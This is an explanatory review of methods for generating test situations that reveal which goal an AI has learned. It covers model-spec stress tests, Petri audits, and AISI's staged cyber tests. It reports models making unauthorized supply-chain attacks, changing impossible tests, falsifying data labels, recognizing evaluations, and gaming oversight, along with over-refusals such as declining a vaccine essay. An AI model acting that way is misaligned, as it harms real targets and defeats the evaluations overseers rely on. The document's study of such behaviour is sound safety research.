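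Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 recordings, from which a network learned to predict what the agent would see after each action. A contractor then watched short clips generated by this network and drew a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for the highest and lowest predicted reward, as in J₊ and J₋. Evaluating all 700 took only ten person-hours.

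The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its attempts. A standard learning algorithm with access to the true reward learned to eat all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of its falls during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

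Rahtz and colleagues also built a world in which the rival goals were to eat apples and to tamper with the reward. The distance between two red blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could and largely ignored the apples, which was the better strategy under that reward signal. The ReQueST agent learned from contractors who had marked any approach to the blocks as bad, and it was the only agent that managed the task.

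One of their checks bears on whether a generator needs disasters in its training data. They removed every recording that contained a fall or a collision with a block, trained a new world model on the rest, and collected new ratings. The agent's safety didn't change significantly. However, the new model didn't have to generate a fall for this to work, because the contractors were told to give the lowest rating as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, and the safe recordings contained plenty of views from near the edge.

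That approach doesn't work when danger comes without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there is no near miss to rate. The contractors also had to recognize danger when they saw it, which would be harder if the tampering were subtler than pushing red blocks around.

The imagined clips were good enough to rate but far from accurate. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If no blocks were visible in the first frame, the model generated some in arbitrary places. Contractors had instructions to give a rating of zero when they couldn't make out what was happening.

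Rahtz and colleagues hoped that such a model would let people check an agent's behaviour before releasing it, but they concluded that theirs didn't match the arena closely enough. They chose some of the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, which they admit would not be possible in the real world.

### Recombining features that always occurred together

In ReQueST the generator supplies questions, but a generator could also help to obtain rival hypotheses. DivDis needs unlabelled pictures in which one rival feature appears without the other, such as cows on sand. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to generate these pictures instead of collecting them. Their method, DiffDiv, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. Repeating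 this on pure noise produces a new image.

Researchers trained diffusion models on three sets of images in which several features always went together. In a set of coloured shapes, for example, every heart had the same colour, so a classifier could identify hearts by either colour or shape. The model trained on this set still produced some hearts in colours that only other shapes had in the training images. Models trained on the other two sets, both photographs of faces, produced similar new combinations of features.

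Whether the diffusion model produced new combinations depended on when training stopped. Scimeca and colleagues used a separate classifier, trained on every combination of the coloured shapes, to measure the share of generated images that showed new ones. Early in training the share was high, but the images did not yet resemble real ones. Late in training the images were nearly perfect but mostly reproduced the pairings the model had seen, so the useful period was in between. A diffusion model that copies its training data more faithfully can therefore be a worse source of distinguishing situations.

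DiffDiv then trains an ensemble of 100 image classifiers. Each must fit the labelled images, and a penalty encourages the classifiers to disagree about 3,000 generated ones. Scimeca and colleagues tried five forms of the penalty, including one adapted from DivDis.

They claim that this is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues", but their results are much weaker. They counted a classifier as following a feature if it scored better on a test of that feature than on tests of the others. The table gives the lowest share of classifiers that still followed the shortcut under any of the five penalties, and the ensemble's average accuracy on ordinary images under that penalty.

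| Images | Shortcut | Share following it, no penalty | With generated images | With real mixed images | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 100% | 89% | 84% | 100% | 78–79% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Ethnicity | 100% | 77% | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| Faces (CelebA) | Pale skin | 100% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 65% |

In the best cases, between 77 and 91 per cent of the classifiers still followed the shortcut. With the DivDis penalty, the figures for generated images were 94, 98 and 100 per cent. The loss of accuracy matters too, because every feature predicted the label in the images used to measure it, so a classifier that had cleanly switched from colour to shape would have lost no accuracy.

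An earlier workshop paper, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), reported larger shifts. The share following colour fell to 75 per cent and the share following ethnicity to 54 per cent, but average accuracy fell to about 60 per cent in both cases. The face task had only two classes, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

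A minority of classifiers may be enough for finding rival hypotheses. If only one in a hundred has learned the intended rule, a few well-chosen labels could pick it out, as in the second stage of DivDis. By this standard DiffDiv partly succeeded, because some of its classifiers used a different feature from the majority, while in an ordinary ensemble none did. But most of those classifiers used the next easiest feature. In the best result for UTKFace, 23 of the 100 classifiers followed gender and none followed age. If age had been the intended rule, no labels for the generated faces would have picked out a classifier that followed it.

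DiffDiv also relied on some real mixed images, in which the features did not go together. Scimeca and colleagues set the strength of each penalty by training on some of these images and checking the result on others, which would not be possible with only the original training data. They do propose a way to choose the stopping point without mixed images, by finding the stage of training at which the ensemble becomes most diverse with the least loss of accuracy.

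### New combinations and new kinds of situation

A green heart is new only as a combination, because the training images contained both green things and hearts. Generating a kind of thing that is entirely absent from the data is a different task, which none of the experiments so far required. Recent work suggests that even recombination is harder than the DiffDiv results imply.

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested recombination under controlled conditions. The researchers rendered simple scenes that combined, for example, ten colours of sphere with ten colours of cube, and trained diffusion models on only some of the 100 pairs. Every colour in the missing pairs still appeared in other pairs. Success on the missing pairs collapsed as the researchers left out more of them. Combining colours with objects was easiest, combining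 them with numbers of objects was harder, and combining them with spatial relations was hardest.

DiffDiv's training data were even sparser, with only one colour for each shape, yet its model produced new combinations. The two results are compatible because Jeong and colleagues checked whether their model produced the particular pair they requested, while DiffDiv accepted any combination. Accidental combinations can help an ensemble diversify, but they are less useful to someone who needs a particular scene, such as a child behind a parked van at dusk.

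Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, explain mathematically why requests for a particular combination can fail. Suppose the Army had photographed three of the four combinations of tank and weather and wanted the fourth. If tank type and weather affect an image independently, the missing distribution follows from the other three:

P(American, sunny) ∝ P(American, cloudy) × P(Soviet, sunny) / P(Soviet, cloudy).

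Each P is a probability distribution over images. The identity is exact under that assumption, but using it with diffusion models introduces two kinds of error. One comes from sampling. A diffusion model learns in which direction to change a noisy image to make it more probable, and the usual shortcut adds up these directions for the different distributions. That sum is generally wrong while noise remains in the image. For example, combining two bell curves with variances of 0.01 and 100 should give a variance of about 0.02, but the shortcut gives 1.

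Newer sampling methods reduce this error but not the second one, which comes from the learned models themselves. An American tank in sunshine is very improbable under all three distributions on the right-hand side, so each model must make its estimate in a region where it had almost no data. If each estimate could be off by a factor of ten, the result could be off by a factor of a thousand. This error dominated in many of the settings Soiffer and colleagues studied, and one of the newer sampling methods made it worse. They conjecture that in some realistic cases no sampling technique can efficiently repair an ordinary diffusion model after training. The Army in the parable could not have used the formula at all, because it had photographed only two of the combinations.

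*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports better samples of unseen combinations in coloured digits and celebrity faces, using concepts that its method extracts from a trained diffusion model. The paper acknowledges that its tests cover only new combinations of known elements. It adds that a large model's training data may contain so many elements that much of what looks new is really a recombination.

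That hope is reasonable for everyday scenes. A current image generator was presumably trained on many pictures of tanks and many of sunny days, so it should be able to generate the tank image that separates type from brightness. The negative results of 2026 come partly from small models trained on artificial scenes, and large commercial generators may recombine familiar elements more reliably. It is hard to tell how much of their success is recombination, because few people can check which combinations were in the training data.

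This hope is weaker when the important element of a situation is missing from the generative model's training data. *Ambiguity Detection*, an online essay about classifiers that can answer "I don't know", considers using a generative model's compressed codes to estimate how much of the space of possible images a classifier labels. It warns that this assumes the codes represent unseen data as well as they represent seen data, which may be the assumption the classifier is supposed to avoid. ReQueST's search through the codes for digit images depends on the same assumption. If the generator had been trained only on the digits 5 to 9, there might have been no code for a recognizable 4, whatever the value of λ.

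Models of behaviour have a similar gap when physical systems behave differently in unusual conditions. Rahtz and colleagues note that a model could not learn how a helicopter responds during aerobatics from recordings of ordinary flight alone, so somebody would have to fly the manoeuvres. For the porcelain cup, they suggest training on a cheaper substitute, such as recordings of a robot dropping plastic cups. The model might then learn about falling without any porcelain cups being broken, though it could also wrongly learn that porcelain bounces like plastic.

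## Scenarios written by language models and their realism

A language model can describe a robot dropping a cup without recordings of cups breaking. If the system under test is also a language model, the description can serve as its whole environment. A page of text and a few invented files can give it a job, an impatient customer and an opportunity to break the rules.

Researchers can produce a distinguishing situation by naming two values or goals and having a language model write requests that bring them into conflict. They give each request to several models and keep the requests that the models handle differently. In one generated request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph saying that moving the company's systems to the cloud will definitely save 50 per cent, with no caveats. A model that puts instructions first will write it, while one that puts the company's interests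 first will warn that the saving is uncertain. Most requests for help with a presentation wouldn't reveal which of these a model prioritizes.

### Value conflicts and gaps in a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated that request for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They were looking for faults in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, had expressed in real conversations. Three models shared the work of writing a request for each pair, along with two versions in which the user already strongly favoured one of the values. After discarding refusals and incomplete attempts, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a more varied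 set of 300,000.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each value in a request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, running from 0 for strong opposition to the value to 6 for strong support. An automated process then placed every answer on the scales. The disagreement score for a request x is

D(x) = max{ SD(r₁, …, r₁₂), SD(s₁, …, s₁₂) },

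where rᵢ and sᵢ are the scores of model i on the two values and SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 1.5 or more as high. If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, D is exactly 1.5. More than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 divided most of them.

This score is higher when the models split evenly. If eleven of the twelve models give the same answer, the request passes the threshold only when the twelfth model's answer is at the opposite end of the scale. The filter could therefore miss a priority that only one model has, so Zhang and colleagues searched for such outliers separately.

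To relate disagreement among models to the specification, the study used the five OpenAI models, which OpenAI had trained to follow the same published specification. If the specification is clear and the models give very different answers, at least one answer should be acceptable. If every answer breaks the rules, the rules may contradict one another. Three judge models read the specification and voted on each answer, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

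| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| From all generated scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by how much the five OpenAI models disagreed. All five failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with the least. Disagreement therefore helped to find suspect cases, although at least one model passed in about 90 per cent of the scenarios with the most disagreement.

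Some of the suspect cases exposed a contradiction in the specification, which tells models to assume good intentions and also to avoid contributing to harm. When a request has both a legitimate research use and a serious risk, refusing breaks the first rule and helping breaks the second. Other cases depended on interpretation. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both had failed to be objective.

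The specification also did not always cover differences that matter to users. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also gave safety advice while others offered nothing more, but the judges passed them all.

A search for disagreement between models would have missed one of the problems, because all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges compared the refusals with the specification and ruled that refusing broke its rule about presenting any point on a spectrum of opinion. The two tank detectors agreed in the same way, because both had learned brightness.

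The judges were not very reliable. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as a failure, the failure rate in the most divisive scenarios would have been 49.4 per cent instead of 9.7. These scenarios may also be the hardest to judge, so some of the increase may reflect the judges' mistakes. OpenAI's o3 wrote requests, answered them and judged the answers, so its blind spots could affect every stage.

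Models can also behave differently for reasons other than their values. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed about many biology requests, mainly because Anthropic had added a safety classifier to Opus. That classifier blocked even a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology.

Refusals during generation are a bigger problem for high-stakes uses. Zhang and colleagues note that their scenarios underrepresent real biological and chemical risks because the generators' safety measures blocked many of the requests. As a result, the method's coverage is weakest for the most dangerous conflicts.

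Random pairing also misses most of the possible conflicts, since 150,000 pairs is less than 3 per cent of the about 5.5 million that 3,307 values can form. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) instead chooses pairs using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic human values, which arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For example, power and achievement are opposite benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare). This axis gives four conflicts, and a second, between openness to change and conservation, brings the total to twelve.

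Unlike random pairing, the theory gives a reason to expect a real trade-off in each pair. Researchers have tested the theory on people in 82 countries, but a trained model's priorities could conflict in other ways. The board presentation, which sets instructions against a company's interests, doesn't correspond neatly to any of the twelve pairs. In both studies, someone also has to name the values beforehand.

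### Audits with simulated users

An agent may go wrong only after an hour of work with files and tools, which a test consisting of a single request and reply would miss. Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, automates longer tests. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create. An auditor model sets up that situation by writing instructions for the target, the model under test. The auditor then plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of bad behaviour.

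In the first tests of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and found cases of deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic says Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make scenarios less obviously artificial.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how often one behaviour occurs. Anthropic contrasts it with Petri, which explores user-supplied scenarios and scores many behaviours in each. Bloom's users describe the behaviour, and the tool determines what to measure and generates many scenarios. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), one model then scores each transcript and another analyses the whole set.

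An audit can reveal which of two goals a model has learned if the seed instruction sets up a situation where the goals lead to different actions. Suppose a coding model has learned either "fix the bug" or "make the tests pass". These goals usually lead to the same behavior, since fixing the bug makes the tests pass. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used five seed instructions that asked for a debugging task with an impossible test, and had the auditor forbid the target model to change the tests. A model whose only goal is to make the tests pass has a reason to change them anyway.

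Errors can enter at every step of such an audit. The seed instructions cover only situations that somebody has thought of. The auditor may give away that the scene is artificial. In tests by Kissane and colleagues, a judge mistook standard Petri transcripts for real ones only 4.6 per cent of the time. A more capable auditor, Claude Opus 4.5, produced more realistic scenes than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When Kissane and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 as judges, the two differed dramatically in how well they picked out staged transcripts. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic calibrated Bloom against human judgement, but that standard is useful only where people agree about the right answer.

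### Staged opportunities for serious harm

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, used a version of Petri to test whether models would attack computer systems they had no permission to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes early results. AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody had apparently left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulated everything the model could reach, so no real system was at risk.

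AISI modelled the test on recent cases in which AI systems attacked real open-source projects. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other systems depend on, so the harm can spread well beyond the original target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of simulation runs, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the still earlier GPT-5.5 in none.

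The system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). Neither account explains the difference, which could come from changes to the test or to what counted as an attack. In both accounts, attacks became much rarer when AISI's instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, falling to 2 of 500 runs in the system card.

A model that completes more attacks isn't necessarily more willing to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a separate test of ability in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. If Sol starts as many unauthorized attacks but finishes fewer, its lower score could reflect less skill. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help separate willingness from skill.

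AISI also ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would normally block such actions, switched off. The results therefore apply to the model alone and don't show how often the product customers use would cause harm.

### A goal or only a behaviour

The model attacked in 29.2 per cent of runs of that scene, but several goals could have produced the attacks. The table lists three of them and what a model with each goal would do under different conditions.

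| Candidate goal | Scope unstated, targets seem simulated | Internet ruled out, targets seem simulated | Scope unstated, targets seem real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the challenge by any means | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Solve it by any means the instructions allow | Attack | Refrain | Attack |
| Solve it without harming anyone real | Attack | Attack | Refrain |

In the first condition, a model with any of the three goals would attack, so repeating that test a thousand times would not distinguish them. Changing one detail is more informative. The drop from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 is evidence that "by any means" doesn't explain most of Astra's attacks, because a model with that goal would have kept attacking. It is also evidence against "without harming anyone real", provided the new wording didn't change how real the targets seemed. But the drop doesn't identify which goal the model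 has, because a model that cares only about avoiding obvious violations would also have stopped.

Astra's behaviour before attacking is similarly ambiguous. It often asked the user for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The requests suggest that authorization has some influence on Astra's behaviour, but going ahead after such a vague reply suggests that the influence is weak, or that Astra took the reply literally.

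Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found a similar contrast in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo then ran 20,000 more trials with a prompt explaining how inaccurate data would harm welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The ordinary rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the warning almost certainly changed Astra's behavior. Astra could have been responding to the harm itself or to a hint about what the testers were looking for.

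Researchers can't safely run the condition in the last column of the table, since it would require real victims or a perfect imitation of them, but an accident has come close to it. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI as saying that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Even behavior against real targets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model believed they were real.

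The programmer Simon Willison found the incident entirely unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. These permissive conditions explain why the agents could act, but a question about their goals remains, which is why they chose to use access that other agents might have left alone.

### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, complicates all of these results. Researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about tests in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The table gives figures from OpenAI's system card and Kissane and colleagues.

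| Setting | Model | Share of runs that mention being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's staged tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's staged tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Reconstructed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original versions of those tasks | Several OpenAI models | 0.76% |
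| Real harmful requests from chat users | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | About 1% |

Astra mentioned tests more often than the earlier OpenAI models in these comparisons, and models mentioned them far more often in staged red-team scenarios than in coding tasks. These figures are minimums for how often models recognize tests, because a model may recognize one without writing that down. The models also sometimes took the original tasks and the chat requests for tests, though both were real.

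The clues can also come from outside the scenario. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (closed computing environments) had identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures. The agent also inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Models are particularly suspicious of planted opportunities to misbehave. One of OpenAI's evaluations contains a honeypot, a vulnerable system that the model has no permission to attack. OpenAI found that models reasoned significantly more about grading and monitoring in this evaluation than in reconstructed everyday tasks. Astra mostly considered whether the evaluators had deliberately made its assignment impossible, and Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot had been set up.

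### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A monitoring model identifies these cases by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI notes that this doesn't show the reasoning caused the behavior, since a model that mentions a test and then behaves well might have behaved well anyway.

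Another approach is to discard the tasks in which a model mentioned being tested and see whether the result changes. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on 54,218 reconstructed coding tasks and counted serious misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, so Astra had 53 per cent fewer. Among tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer. The difference therefore doesn't seem to depend on the models' stated awareness of being tested, though unstated awareness could still have affected it.

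Kissane and colleagues made the impossible-test scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them as staged. Their changes raised the share of staged transcripts that a judge mistook for real ones from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic versions, but the uncertainty was large.

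This is mildly reassuring about ordinary coding tests. It doesn't show that recognising a staged scene has no effect, because the judge could still pick out the staged transcript about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99 per cent sure which situation it is in. Their changes also altered the code and tools in the scene, not just its realism. A more direct experiment would keep the scene fixed and change only whether the model believes it is real.

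In AISI's tests of Astra, the model often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulated environment. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do outside the laboratory. But AISI adds that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorized actions. A model that intends to spare real targets can still harm them if it makes this mistake.

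### Why a recognized test can be uninformative

A distinguishing situation has to separate the goals as the model understands the situation, and not just as the researchers do. Suppose the two candidates are "never exceed your authority" and "exceed it whenever that helps and nobody is testing you". Write t for the probability that the model takes a scene for a test, and b for the chance that the second goal leads to a violation when it doesn't. The first goal predicts no violations, and the second predicts them at a rate of

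(1 − t) × b.

If b is 10 per cent and the model recognizes half of the tests, a model with the second goal should commit violations in 5 per cent of runs. It would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a violation, so a clean record would be strong evidence for the first goal. If the model recognizes 99 per cent of the tests, the expected violation rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and a model with the second goal has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record over 100 runs. Evidence as strong as before would take about 5,100 runs. If the model recognizes every test, no number of runs can distinguish the two goals, because a model with either one would behave perfectly.

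Apollo similarly concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, because Astra showed so much evaluation awareness and Apollo had so little time for testing.

Bad behaviour can be uninformative for the same reason. A model that attacks anything and a model that attacks only imaginary targets will both attack in a simulation they have recognized, so the test could make the second model look more dangerous than it is.

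A low average rate of test recognition doesn't remove the problem. Astra mentioned being tested in less than a tenth of the reconstructed coding tasks, but most of those tasks offered no opportunity for serious harm. If such an opportunity reveals the test, t could be close to 1 in the runs that would distinguish between the goals.

### Scenarios rebuilt from real use

Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use. For its 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI took past work by its own employees and kept each conversation up to the last turn. It then had Astra write a new ending, while another model simulated the responses from Astra's tools. A judge that compared each new ending with the original mistook the new one for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. For a perfect imitation, the rate would be 50 per cent.

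Kissane and colleagues kept Petri's invented conversations but gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model), tool definitions and codebases. These real materials produced the increase from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. Their judge compared each staged session with unrelated real programming sessions, so their score and OpenAI's aren't directly comparable. Both scores depend on the judge, and a judge weaker than the target model may miss clues that the target would notice.

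Real materials helped much less in another, high-stakes scenario, where the target learned that it faced shutdown and had a chance to prevent it. Even with the real materials, the judge almost never mistook the transcript for a real one. Rewriting the seed instruction to be more detailed and plausible raised the score to 15.0 per cent, and adding the materials raised it only to 19.3. The remaining clue was the situation itself, since companies rarely give a coding assistant a chance to stop its own shutdown.

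Genuine situations can fail this test too. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations, it was most likely to call the harmful ones staged. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A developer who keeps only scenarios that look realistic to a judge with this bias will therefore discard some dangerous situations that do happen. ReQueST's likelihood penalty could similarly filter out rare trajectories.

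Replaying ordinary tasks avoids implausible scenarios but seldom produces dangerous ones. If a harmful goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour in only one task in 100,000, a sample of 54,218 tasks has about a 58 per cent chance of containing no such task. Even with a larger sample, OpenAI could not replay a kind of emergency that is absent from its records.

AISI based its simulation on past incidents instead of ordinary work, so the scenario was both dangerous and known to be possible. The institute believes it can scale this method up considerably. It also says a full assessment requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

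## Who can answer the question a generated situation poses

In the maze experiments, code could check whether the mouse had reached the cheese in each new level, but most goals have no such check. When two of these goals call for different behavior in a situation, a person has to say which behavior they want. That person may be unable to understand the situation, may be deceived by it, or may give an answer that depends on the wording of the question.

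### Queries nobody can read

The best-known failure is a 1992 experiment in which Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried to train a classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5 and 7, using membership queries. These are examples that the learner makes up and asks someone to label. Their algorithm starts with one picture of each digit. Points on the straight line between the two pictures are blends of them, and a binary search along the line should find where 5 turns into 7.

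In earlier work, Baum and Lang had tried query learning on artificial networks, which, unlike people, can label any input. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) describes many of the images as hybrid characters with no natural meaning.

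*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) gives the fullest account of Baum and Lang's experiment. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for each blend, so they let them scan through the images with a mouse and click on one at the edge of recognizability. The resulting classifier did worse than three ordinary methods that learned from additional real digits. It also did worse than a baseline that used no human answers and put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line between them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse than the classifier.

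Many researchers concluded that membership queries were useless in practice. Bary objects to this conclusion, arguing that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and that the algorithm made no use of ordinary examples. The objection is a good one for queries about goals. Unclear images come from searching for the exact boundary, as happened with the tank detector's pictures of intermediate brightness. An American tank in sunshine isn't near the boundary between American and Soviet tanks, so anyone who knows tanks can label it.

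The usual remedy is to choose queries from a pool of real, unlabelled examples. Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that this can require many more labels than synthesizing queries freely, even when the pool is a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Suppose a straight line separates "yes" from "no" in a square, and the learner is allowed to misclassify a share ε of cases. Choosing from a pool takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε in the worst case, while free synthesis takes a number proportional to ln(1/ε). For an error of one in 1,000, that is on the order of 1,000 labels against about 7, ignoring constants.

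The gap arises because real examples can lie along a curve where a straight line could separate any one of them from the rest. A learner restricted to those examples may have to ask about nearly every one to find the right line. A learner that can also ask about points off the curve can narrow down where that line is.

That advantage assumes correct answers, which Baum and Lang didn't get. It also disappears for some rules. If the answer is "yes" only within one short interval and nothing indicates where it is, Wang and Dughmi show that synthesis gives no exponential saving either. A goal that goes wrong only in one narrow, unsuspected range of conditions would take many queries to find, with or without synthesis.

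A compromise is to let the learner alter real examples slightly. In translation, for example, it could change one word of a sentence it has already seen and ask for the new translation. Bary proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, changing a single feature can be enough to learn some rules that are probably intractable to learn from examples alone. Such queries should stay readable, but they can't produce a situation that differs in many ways at once from everything in the data.

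Another compromise is to use a generator that has learned to produce natural examples. In *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, Schumann and Rehbein (2019) used such a generator to write sentences near a classifier's boundary between favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Schumann, the only annotator, didn't know which method had produced each sentence. He skipped 21 to 28 per cent of the generated sentences as neutral or uninterpretable, compared with 34 to 39 per cent of the real ones.

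The queries were readable but dull. Typical examples were "a complete mess" and "the acting is excellent". The queries' median length was four or five words, against nine or ten for real sentences, and about half of those the annotator labelled already existed word for word in the collection of real reviews. Per query, the classifier learned most from real sentences close to the points the algorithm selected. The generated sentences were better only per minute of the annotator's time.

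### The diamond and the camera

An overseer can correctly understand everything a scene shows and still be wrong about what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others tamper with the camera or let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake.

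If the system can predict that a fake will make the camera show a diamond, its internal calculations presumably represent the fake. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an additional part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple scenes where people can be confident of the answer.

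Two hypotheses about the system's goal fit that training. A "direct translator" reports what the system's calculations imply about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both give the same answers in the training scenes. If the system's predictions are right, the answers differ exactly where the person would be mistaken.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 new scenes, and in ten of them a fake deceives the overseer. In the other 990, the human simulator and the direct translator agree, so the labels can't distinguish them. In the ten deceptive scenes, the overseer says the diamond is there, which matches the human simulator's answer, so each label counts against the direct translator. A better search makes this worse, because an acquisition function based on disagreement would rank those ten scenes first, and training on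 the overseer's answers would teach the reporter to repeat the overseer's mistakes.

The labels have to come from someone who knows more than the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the result, since the operator knows what was done. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, which can be caught by comparing it with the operator's label.

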